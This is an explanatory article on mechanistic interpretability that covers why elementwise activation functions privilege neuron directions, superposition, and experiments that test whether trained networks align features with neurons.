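# Privileged bases and activation functions designed for interpretable neurons

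## Neurons, features and bases

A neural network represents information as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A *basis* is a set of axes that define a vector's coordinates. A basis is *privileged* when the network's architecture or training treats those axes differently from rotated ones. Privileged bases matter to people who study how networks work inside and hope that a single coordinate of a layer, a *neuron*, might represent a single recognisable thing in the input, such as a curve in an image. Some researchers have tried to make this more likely by redesigning the activation function, the nonlinear formula that a network applies between its matrix multiplications. Most of the later discussion refers back to the attempt in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

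The hope is part of mechanistic interpretability, the project of reverse engineering a trained network into parts people can understand. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a compiled computer program. The activations, the numbers that flow through the network on a particular input, correspond to the program's variables, and a line of code makes little sense without knowing what its variables hold.

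Studying the parts of a layer's vector is more practical than studying the whole vector, because there are far too many possible vectors. If each coordinate in a layer of only 100 is either high or low, there are 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, and nobody can inspect them one by one. But if each coordinate has a meaning that doesn't depend on the others, 100 explanations are enough. Elhage and colleagues describe this in general terms as the difference between understanding N features and understanding a volume that grows like exp(N). This approach depends on dividing the space along the right directions, since the wrong ones give parts that make sense only in combination.

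### One transformer block

The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that vector. The running sum, called the *residual stream*, is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest.

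Each block of the transformer adds to the stream twice. An attention layer goes first and moves information from the streams of some tokens to the streams of others. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each token's vector $x$ separately:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{out}}\, a$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, applied to each coordinate separately, and the formula omits constant offsets (biases). Each hidden unit has a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and a matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The dot product of the row with $x$ measures how far $x$ points in the row's direction, and $\sigma$ turns the result into the unit's activation $a_i$. The unit then adds its column to the stream, scaled by $a_i$. People usually mean these hidden units, after the activation function, when they refer to a transformer's neurons. Each MLP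 layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Without $\sigma$ the two matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and the hidden layer would be a bookkeeping device. The simplest common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

Many transformers use GeLU, the Gaussian error linear unit, a smoothed relative of ReLU with the close approximation

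$$\text{GeLU}(z) \approx z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7z), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

An input of 2 gives about 1.94, and an input of −3 gives about −0.02. An input of −1 gives about −0.15, so moderately negative inputs produce small negative outputs where ReLU would output zero.

One more operation sits between the stream and each layer. LayerNorm takes the whole vector, subtracts its mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $s$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$ to each coordinate:

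$$\text{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i - \mu}{s} + \beta_i$$

Engineers include LayerNorm because it keeps the numbers in a healthy range and makes training easier. As a side effect, it removes the vector's overall size. With $\gamma_i = 1$ and $\beta_i = 0$, the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.73, and becomes roughly (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The vector (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes the same vector. Elhage and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that everything in LayerNorm except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. Simplified accounts of the transformer often leave LayerNorm out for this reason.

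### Axes and directions

A point one unit to the right of the origin and one unit up has coordinates (1, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first axis runs through the point, changes its coordinates to (√2, 0), or about (1.41, 0). The point hasn't moved, and its distance from the origin is still √2. But judged by its coordinates alone, it has changed from an equal mixture of two parts to a pure case of the first coordinate.

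The numbers in a vector of activations likewise depend on the axes as well as on the content. The hidden layer of an MLP has special axes because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. In their later papers, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the coordinates of layers with such a privileged basis.

What one hopes to find along an axis is a *feature*: a property of the input that the network represents. The usual picture gives each feature a direction in activation space. If features $1, 2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ and have directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is the sum

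$$f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \cdots$$

In word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if "gender" and "royalty" each had a direction of their own. A neuron in the next layer can respond to a feature stored as a direction in one step, because a single dot product picks out that direction. Storing features this way requires only the map from features to activations to be linear. The computation that works out from raw text that a sentence is about royalty can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

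The definition of a feature is much less settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, describes the notion as central yet elusive. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider several definitions and find a fault in each. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat" does. If features must be concepts that people understand, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding model may have discovered that chemists haven't. They settle for properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Most work on interpretable neurons assumes that a feature is a single number with a single direction, and its results depend on that assumption. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, questions the assumption and argues that a model's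 features need not form a basis or a dictionary for its activations.

### Neurons that respond to one thing, and neurons that don't

A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to one feature and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. The standard examples of both come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that a group then at OpenAI examined neuron by neuron. It has around 10,000 neurons by Distill's count.

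In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in an early layer of that network that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. The evidence that these neurons are curve detectors is about as good as the evidence for a monosemantic neuron gets. Images optimised to excite one of them show curves. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one detector, its activation faded and the detector for the next orientation took over. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledge that these tests don't fully exclude the possibility that the neurons also respond to some other, rare stimulus.

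Neuron 4e:55 of the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that activate it most strongly contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which is evidence against the neuron detecting some subtle visual quality common to all three. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues concede that they can't rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together.

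Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, as well as the neurons themselves. A weight between two monosemantic neurons has a simple meaning, for example that evidence of wheels counts towards a car. If each neuron has five meanings, the weight stands for 25 possible connections at once, and Olah and colleagues note that nobody can consider those separately. The problem seems to be worse in language models than in vision models. In the 2021 paper on transformers, Elhage and colleagues reported little progress in understanding MLP neurons, except for some at about 5% of the model's depth that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

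### Superposition

A case in InceptionV1 suggests why training would produce a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A layer in the middle of the network has a clean car neuron, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had therefore already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and guessed that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

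Superposition has since come to mean, more precisely, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, since a space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and the superposition hypothesis is that networks use these to represent the extra features. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too.

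*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that training can produce this in a network small enough to check. The input is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T} h + b)$$

Column i of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$. The paper's opening illustration uses n = 5 and m = 2, and *Alternative Models of Superposition* counts 15 trainable parameters in that model.

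Elhage and colleagues studied how five features of differing importance are represented as directions in a two-dimensional space. When all the features are always present, the two most important have directions at right angles and the other three are not represented. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth is still not represented. At 90% sparsity, all five are represented, and their directions form a pentagon.

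In an opposite pair, feature A points to +1 on a line and feature B to −1. If only A is present, at full strength, then h = 1. The reading for A is 1 and the reading for B is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so both are correct. If A and B are both present at full strength, they cancel, h is 0, and the network recovers neither. At 80% sparsity, exactly one of the two is present in 32% of inputs and both are present in only 4%, so one dimension is usually enough for two features. In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. With arrows of length 1, an active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each of its neighbours, which ReLU lets through. A negative bias $b$ can push those readings below zero, but it also lowers the reading of the active feature.

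The ReLU is essential. For a version of the model without it, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \left(W_j \cdot W_i\right)^2$$

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises with each overlap between them. In the linear model, representing more than m features never lowers the total loss. With ReLU, and with inputs that contain a single feature at full strength, the overlap term becomes $I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$, so feature vectors that point away from each other add nothing to the loss through their overlap. As the data gets sparser, single-feature inputs make up a larger share of the inputs that contain any features.

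Later work has kept the toy model and varied its conditions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important. If the model represents at most m features, their directions can stay perpendicular. If it represents more than m but fewer than n, the directions have to overlap and some features are still left out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses 1,000 features of unequal frequency and reports that more common features are better represented, that the lengths of the feature vectors cluster around 1 and 0, and that weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) changes the degree of superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes little interference under mild compression and a great deal under severe compression.

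This shows that superposition can happen and why it would benefit a network, but not that it happens in language models. The experimenters specified the toy network's features, and nobody has a list of the features in English text. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to more than one feature, such as cats and cars. Superposition is a hypothesis about the representation that could explain this observation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons change with both features, so both are polysemantic, even though the layer has no more features than dimensions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each coordinate one meaning.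 This doesn't work for the pentagon, because two axes can't give five features an axis each. Interpreting that layer requires more directions than it has coordinates. Researchers now look for such directions in trained models with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rebuild each activation vector from a few directions at a time.

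## Why an elementwise activation function singles out neuron directions

The argument that neurons are special starts from a layer where they aren't. Suppose a hidden layer has no activation function, so that an input $x$ becomes $h = W_{\text{in}}\,x$ and the layer's output is $W_{\text{out}}\,h$. Take any invertible matrix $M$, multiply it into $W_{\text{in}}$, and multiply its inverse into $W_{\text{out}}$. The output stays the same:

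$$(W_{\text{out}}M^{-1})(M W_{\text{in}})\,x = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\,x$$

The hidden vector changes from $h$ to $Mh$. If $M$ is a 45-degree rotation, a hidden vector of (3, 1) becomes about (1.41, 2.83). The two networks give the same output for every input, so their behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates. But someone who had worked out what the first coordinate meant in one network would have to start again in the other.

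*Softmax Linear Units* uses this argument to explain why people study word embeddings through directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". If that difference is $d$ in the original network, it is $Md$ in the altered one, and the next layer can pick it out equally well. Statements about single coordinates don't carry over, and statements about angles generally don't either, unless $M$ is a rotation or a reflection. For example, the invertible matrix that leaves (1, 0) where it is and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns two perpendicular directions into directions 45 degrees apart.

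### Inserting an activation function

An MLP's hidden layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(z)$, where $z = W_{\text{in}}\,x$ is the input to the activation function $\sigma$. Replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $MW_{\text{in}}$, for a matrix $M$, changes $\sigma(z)$ to $\sigma(Mz)$. Adjusting $W_{\text{out}}$ can undo this change only if $M$ can be moved outside $\sigma$, so that $\sigma(Mz) = M'\sigma(z)$ for some matrix $M'$.

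Let $\sigma$ be ReLU, let $z$ be (1, −1), and let $R$ be the anticlockwise rotation by 45 degrees. Without the rotation, ReLU replaces the −1 with zero. With it, $z$ first becomes (√2, 0), which has no negative coordinate for ReLU to remove, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = (1, 0), \qquad R^{-1}\,\text{ReLU}(Rz) = (1, -1)$$

Replacing $R^{-1}$ with another matrix doesn't repair this either. ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0). If the vectors are rotated first, ReLU gives about (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). A matrix that converted the original outputs into the outputs for the rotated vectors would have to send (1, 0) to two different places.

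So the general test is whether there is an invertible matrix $N$ such that

$$\sigma(Mz) = N\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

If such an $N$ exists, then $M$ passes through $\sigma$, and multiplying $N^{-1}$ into $W_{\text{out}}$ cancels it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) call the set of matrices that pass the *intertwiner group* of $\sigma$ in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. The architecture privileges no basis if all rotations pass, but it privileges the neuron basis if the only matrices that pass are those that reorder the coordinates or change their scale or sign.

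Training can also privilege a basis in a layer where the architecture doesn't. For example, the training objective may penalise the sum of the activations' absolute values. This penalty is 2 for the vector (1, 1) but only about 1.41 after a rotation to (0, √2), so it favours vectors that lie along the coordinate axes. A penalty on the sum of squares has no such effect, because it is 2 for both vectors. Optimisers can also depend on the basis. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) suspect that the widely used Adam optimiser singles out coordinates of the residual stream, because it rescales the update to each weight separately.

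### Which matrices pass through

Godfrey and colleagues prove that an elementwise function has few symmetries if $\sigma$ is continuous, nonlinear, and differentiable at all but finitely many points. Every matrix that passes through such a function has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column, so it can reorder the coordinates and multiply each one by a number, but it can't mix them.

The proof looks at slopes. Suppose the first row of $M$ did mix two coordinates. The test would then require

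$$\sigma(m_1 z_1 + m_2 z_2) = n_1\,\sigma(z_1) + n_2\,\sigma(z_2)$$

for all $z_1$ and $z_2$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $z_1$ gives

$$m_1\,\sigma'(m_1 z_1 + m_2 z_2) = n_1\,\sigma'(z_1)$$

If we hold $z_1$ fixed and vary $z_2$, the right side stays constant, but the left side changes unless $\sigma$ has the same slope everywhere, which would make its graph a straight line. So for any other $\sigma$, no row of $M$ can mix coordinates. Since $M$ is invertible, each row's single nonzero entry must fall in a different column.

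The remaining question is which numbers $c$ make $\sigma(cz)$ a fixed multiple of $\sigma(z)$ for every number $z$. The answer depends on the activation function. Godfrey and colleagues work it out for ReLU, GeLU, the sigmoid and powers. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) gives the result for tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

| Activation function | Matrices that pass through | Reason |
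|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | All invertible matrices | There is nothing to get past |
| ReLU | Permutations with positive rescaling | $\max(cz, 0) = c\,\max(z, 0)$ when $c > 0$ |
| GeLU | Permutations | Only $c = 1$ works |
| Sigmoid | Permutations | Only $c = 1$ works |
| tanh | Permutations with sign flips | $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ |
| $z^p$, for a whole number $p \geq 2$ | Permutations with any nonzero rescaling | $(cz)^p = c^p z^p$ |

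A permutation reorders the coordinates. The last row shows why the test allows $N$ to differ from $M$. Doubling the input to a squaring function quadruples the output, so $N$ must contain a 4 where $M$ contains a 2.

GeLU closely resembles ReLU, but it lacks ReLU's exact scaling symmetry. By the approximation $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7z)$, doubling an input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.85 to 1.94, a factor of about 2.3. Doubling an input from −1 to −2 moves the output from −0.15 to −0.06, a factor of about 0.4. No single multiple fits both cases, so rescaling is not an exact symmetry of GeLU, even where the mismatch would barely affect a network. The mismatch is mild. For normally distributed inputs, Godfrey and colleagues find that the root-mean-square gap between $\text{GeLU}(cz)$ and $c\,\text{GeLU}(z)$ approaches $0.127c$ as $c$ grows. The root-mean-square size of $c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$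 is about $0.71c$.

The symmetries that remain make some properties of a neuron arbitrary, but they don't mix one neuron with another. As *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) notes, every elementwise function satisfies $P\sigma(z) = \sigma(Pz)$ for any permutation $P$. A layer of n neurons therefore has n! equivalent orderings, so a neuron's index is arbitrary. With ReLU, the scale is arbitrary too. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change what the network computes. So a ReLU neuron that reaches 10 isn't necessarily more important than one that reaches 1. With tanh, the sign is arbitrary, so a neuron whose activation rises for curves is equivalent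 to one whose activation falls for them.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on trained networks. They took small image classifiers with about 87% accuracy and transformed the weights going into one layer, using either random rotations or random permutations with positive rescaling, which have the same effect before or after ReLU. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy fell significantly more with the rotations. This fits the theory, because the next layer's weights can exactly cancel a permutation or a positive rescaling, but they cannot cancel a rotation for all inputs.

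### Recovering the axes from the symmetries

For ReLU, one can also recover the neurons from the symmetries. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the matrices which pass through ReLU are exactly those that map the set of positive neuron axes to itself. They also prove that any finite set of directions that all these matrices map to itself consists entirely of neuron axes, pointing forwards or backwards. A set containing (1, 1), for example, would have to be infinite, because rescaling the first coordinate by 2 gives (2, 1), rescaling it by 3 gives (3, 1), and so on, whereas (1, 0) keeps its direction under every rescaling. They suggest that the theorem might justify the common practice of studying single neurons instead of arbitrary combinations of them.

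That justification depends on the rescaling, so it doesn't carry over to GeLU, which commutes only with permutations. Permuting n coordinates can send a given direction to at most n! directions, so every direction belongs to a finite set that the permutations preserve, and (1, 1, …, 1) doesn't move. GeLU still has a privileged basis, since it doesn't commute with rotations in general. But the individual axes stand out because GeLU computes each output coordinate from one input coordinate, and its symmetries alone are not enough to identify them.

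The theorem identifies directions that the activation function treats specially, but it doesn't establish how training uses them. A trained network could still store its features along other directions.

### Testing the definition on harder cases

A layer with linear maps on both sides is the simplest case, and it covers more of a transformer than one might expect. Elhage and colleagues class token embeddings, the residual stream and the vectors inside attention layers as non-privileged, and only the MLP activations as privileged. Their toy model of superposition has no privileged basis either. Because it stores features with $W$ and reads them out with $W^{T}$, the freedom there is a little smaller. For a rotation or reflection $O$,

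$$(OW)^{T}(OW) = W^{T}O^{T}O\,W = W^{T}W$$

so one can turn the whole arrangement of features without affecting the reconstruction, but one can't stretch it. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions can point any way up. When Elhage and colleagues compared trained models of this kind, they rotated and flipped the solutions to line them up.

**Gated units.** Many recent language models have replaced GeLU with a unit that multiplies two numbers. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the version called SwiGLU, which the Llama and OLMo models use:

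$$a_i = \text{Swish}(g_i)\cdot u_i, \qquad g = W_{\text{gate}}\,x, \quad u = W_{\text{in}}\,x$$

Swish is $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, another smoothed relative of ReLU. No nonlinear function acts on $u$ itself, but $u$ still can't be rotated freely, because the multiplication ties each $u_i$ to its own gate. Suppose the gates, after Swish, are (1, 0), and $u$ is (1, 1). The product is (1, 0). Rotating $u$ by 45 degrees gives (0, √2), which makes the product (0, 0), and no matrix can recover (1, 0) from that. The changes a matrix can undo are reordering both branches in the same way and multiplying a $u_i$ by any nonzero number. The basis is therefore privileged, and it stays privileged in a bilinear layer, which drops the Swish and multiplies the two branches directly.

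The freedom in $u_i$ includes its sign. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of a neuron's linear input weights and output weights together leaves its behaviour unchanged. They also note that a gated neuron can have strong activations of either sign. When its gate is open, it adds its output vector to the residual stream if $u_i$ is positive and subtracts it if $u_i$ is negative, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add. The two ends of a gated neuron's axis could therefore mean different things, so anyone explaining the neuron has to look at both.

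**Softmax.** The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax isn't elementwise, because each output depends on every input through the sum in the denominator. Reordering the inputs still just reorders the outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, notes that adding the same number to every input also leaves the outputs unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Apart from such shifts, only permutations pass through softmax. The vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2) both give (0.5, 0.5), but after a 45-degree rotation they give about (0.20, 0.80) and (0.06, 0.94). As with ReLU, no function of the original outputs can give the new ones, because equal outputs have become different. A function can therefore privilege a basis without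 being elementwise. Softmax linear units, which multiply each input by the corresponding softmax output, rely on this kind of dependence between neurons.

**Isotropic functions.** The remaining case is a nonlinear function that privileges no basis at all. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, studies functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sigma(\lVert x \rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

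Here $\lVert x \rVert$ is the vector's length. The function changes the length and keeps the line along which the vector points. A rotation $R$ doesn't affect lengths, so

$$f(Rx) = \sigma(\lVert Rx \rVert)\,\frac{Rx}{\lVert Rx \rVert} = R\,\sigma(\lVert x \rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} = R f(x)$$

The vector (1, −1) has length 1.41. With tanh as $\sigma$, the function shortens it to length 0.89, which gives about (0.63, −0.63). Rotating the vector first gives (1.41, 0), which the function shortens to (0.89, 0), and rotating back gives (0.63, −0.63) again. The function is nonlinear, since doubling the input to (2, −2) gives only (0.70, −0.70).

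Bird compares how elementwise and isotropic functions respond to a small change in the input. With an elementwise function, a small change to coordinate i affects only output i, by an amount that depends on $x_i$. The response of an isotropic function has two parts, one equal in all directions and one along $x$. The isotropic function therefore singles out only the direction of $x$, which differs from input to input.

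Any matrix factors into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (with reflections allowed). The extra symmetry of isotropic activation functions lets one move both rotations of a middle layer into its neighbours, so that each unit in one layer connects to a single unit in the next. Bird did this to image classifiers with a hidden layer of 100 units. The rewriting changed their outputs by less than 0.001%, and removing the 50 weakest units afterwards changed them by 3 to 4%. These experiments test whether the rewriting preserves the network's function. Bird treats tanh as a placeholder and doesn't claim that the networks compete with ordinary ones.

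RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm used in transformers, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. With a single learned scale for the whole vector, it is isotropic because it sets every vector to the same length and keeps its direction. Elhage and colleagues note that this operation is identical in any orthonormal basis (one whose axes are perpendicular and have unit length).

### Privileged, aligned and interpretable

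Discussions of interpretable neurons often conflate four claims: that features are directions, that a layer's basis is privileged, that the features align with that basis, and that people can understand the neurons. Each of the first three claims can be true even if the one after it is false.

A representation can have features as directions without having a privileged basis. Word embeddings, for example, have a direction for gender, but their coordinates are arbitrary. An isotropic layer could likewise store every feature as a direction without having neurons in any meaningful sense.

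A privileged basis need not be aligned with any features, because the privilege comes from the layer's design and alignment comes from training. Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for the question of alignment to make sense. In *Toy Models of Superposition* they describe a case where the privilege makes little practical difference. They put a ReLU on the hidden layer of their toy model, which only has to reproduce its input. When that layer had biases, training made them all positive, which avoided the ReLU's effect. If each neuron has a bias of 10 and its input varies between −1 and 1, the ReLU never removes anything, and the next layer can subtract the 10. Within that range the layer is linear, so any small enough rotated copy of the features would work as well. The basis still counts as privileged because the symmetry test covers every possible $z$, including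 values that never occur in the network.

Superposition is a more general reason that features fail to align with axes, since it involves more features than there are axes. Elhage and colleagues order the properties of a representation from weak to strong: decomposable into features, linear, free of superposition, and basis-aligned. They expect the first two to be widespread and the last two to hold only sometimes.

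A neuron that aligns with a feature may still be hard to understand. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues consider the possibility that some puzzling neurons represent true features that people find hard to grasp. A few neurons that made no sense at first became obvious once someone proposed the right hypothesis, so failing to explain a neuron doesn't prove that it mixes several features.

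An understandable neuron is weak evidence for alignment if most other directions in the layer look equally understandable. Godfrey and colleagues cite earlier work in which many different combinations of neurons appeared to have a coherent meaning. A study therefore has to compare neurons with other directions in the same layer to support alignment.

### Why one might expect alignment anyway

The symmetry argument allows features to align with neurons but doesn't explain why they would. The explanation has to lie in what the activation function computes. When a layer only stores features, the axes don't matter, as the toy model with positive biases shows, but when it computes something nonlinear about a feature, that feature has to reach a neuron in a usable form.

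The absolute value is a simple example, which Elhage and colleagues use in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Two ReLU neurons can compute it exactly:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose a layer has to output $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ separately. Four neurons are enough if each receives a different one of $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. Each neuron then responds to the positive or the negative part of one feature.

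If the neurons are turned by 45 degrees, they read $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and the negatives of both (ignoring a constant factor). A linear readout can still recover $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the same number of neurons, but it can't recover $|x_1|$. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) together switch on each of the four neurons exactly once, at strength 1, and so do (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any weighted sum of the neurons, with or without a constant, must therefore have the same total over the first pair as over the second. The correct totals for $|x_1|$ are 2 and 0. Training the output weights can't fix this, but moving the neurons back to the feature directions does.

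This encourages features to align with neurons during training, and the effect is stronger the more a layer depends on its nonlinearity. An isotropic function would not favor any particular set of axes. But Elhage and colleagues warn that this incentive competes with superposition, and is outweighed if the gains from representing extra features are large enough. The balance depends on the data and the task, so the activation function alone doesn't determine it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes the experimental evidence as unsettled, with an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency to align.

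## Whether trained networks put features on neuron directions

The first tests of alignment used image classifiers and gave conflicting results. Researchers often studied a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what those images shared. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his co-authors did the same for random directions in a network's last feature layer. An image's score along such a direction is a weighted sum of the activations of all the layer's neurons, with the weights drawn at random. The top images for random directions looked as meaningful as the top images for neurons, which suggested that individual neurons were no more meaningful than random directions.

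This comparison relied on people looking at sets of images. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this visual inspection with a count. They assembled Broden, a dataset of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. They examined the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which had been trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. A convolutional unit applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its output is a map of where it responds.

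For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues kept only the positions where its activation was in the top 0.5% over the whole dataset. They compared this region, $M_k$, with the region $L_c$ that carries the label for concept $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The sums run over images, and the ratio ("intersection over union") is 1 if the two regions always coincide. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each exceed it if they overlap by 8 pixels. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

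Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256-dimensional activations and scored the new coordinates in the same way. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%. If most directions were as interpretable as neurons, the rotation would have changed which concepts the coordinates matched but not how many. Across partial rotations, the drop grew as the rotation got larger.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times each on two other AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scene categories and one on objects. The count fell in both. To check whether a network could still use the rotated layer, they froze a scene classifier up to that point, rotated the frozen output, and retrained the layers above it from scratch. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, 51.9% after retraining without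 the rotation and 51.7% after retraining with it. The rotation therefore barely affected accuracy, even though it removed most of the coordinates' meaning to people. The symmetry argument predicts the small effect on accuracy, because the rotation came after the activation function and the next layer starts with a linear map that can undo it.

### Why the two tests could disagree

The images that activate a direction most strongly can make it seem to detect a single concept when it actually mixes several. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to cars, each with activations up to 10, and dogs and cars never appear together. A direction that weights the dog neuron by 0.9 and the car neuron by 0.44 gives dog images scores of up to 9 and car images scores of up to 4.4. The top images all show dogs, and cars appear only further down the list. Zhou and colleagues found a real case like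 this after a rotation, where the best direction for detecting heads had top images that looked highly consistent but a lower overlap score over the whole dataset than the best single unit. For most of the five concepts they compared this way, though, the single unit did better on both its top images and its overlap score.

The choice of layer may also matter. The last hidden layers of a classifier like AlexNet are fully connected, so each neuron takes input from the whole layer below. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that hidden neurons in such layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. Images optimised to excite one of them showed a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. If individual neurons already respond to a mix of concepts, random combinations of neurons won't look much less interpretable.

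The rotation test shows that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, but random directions are a weak baseline. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/16, so a random rotation would almost never align an axis with a feature that lies off the original axes. The test also counts only the best-matching concept for each unit, so a polysemantic unit scores as well as a monosemantic one.

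The amount of alignment also depended on more than the activation function. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values over a batch of training images, the number of detected concepts dropped significantly, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They guess that the normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes of a layer.

### Retraining after a rotation

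Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, applied the rotation before the activation function instead of after it, where the later layers should not be able to undo it. Godfrey and colleagues had done this for one layer at a time. Brown and colleagues did it throughout a small image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated the inputs to the first layer's activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the layers above it. They then did the same for the second layer, and so on up the network.

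Retraining didn't recover the lost accuracy, and freezing more layers increased the error. The rotated layers did about as badly as the same layers with random weights that were never trained. Rotating a single layer also raised the error significantly, and raised it more for layers deeper in the network.

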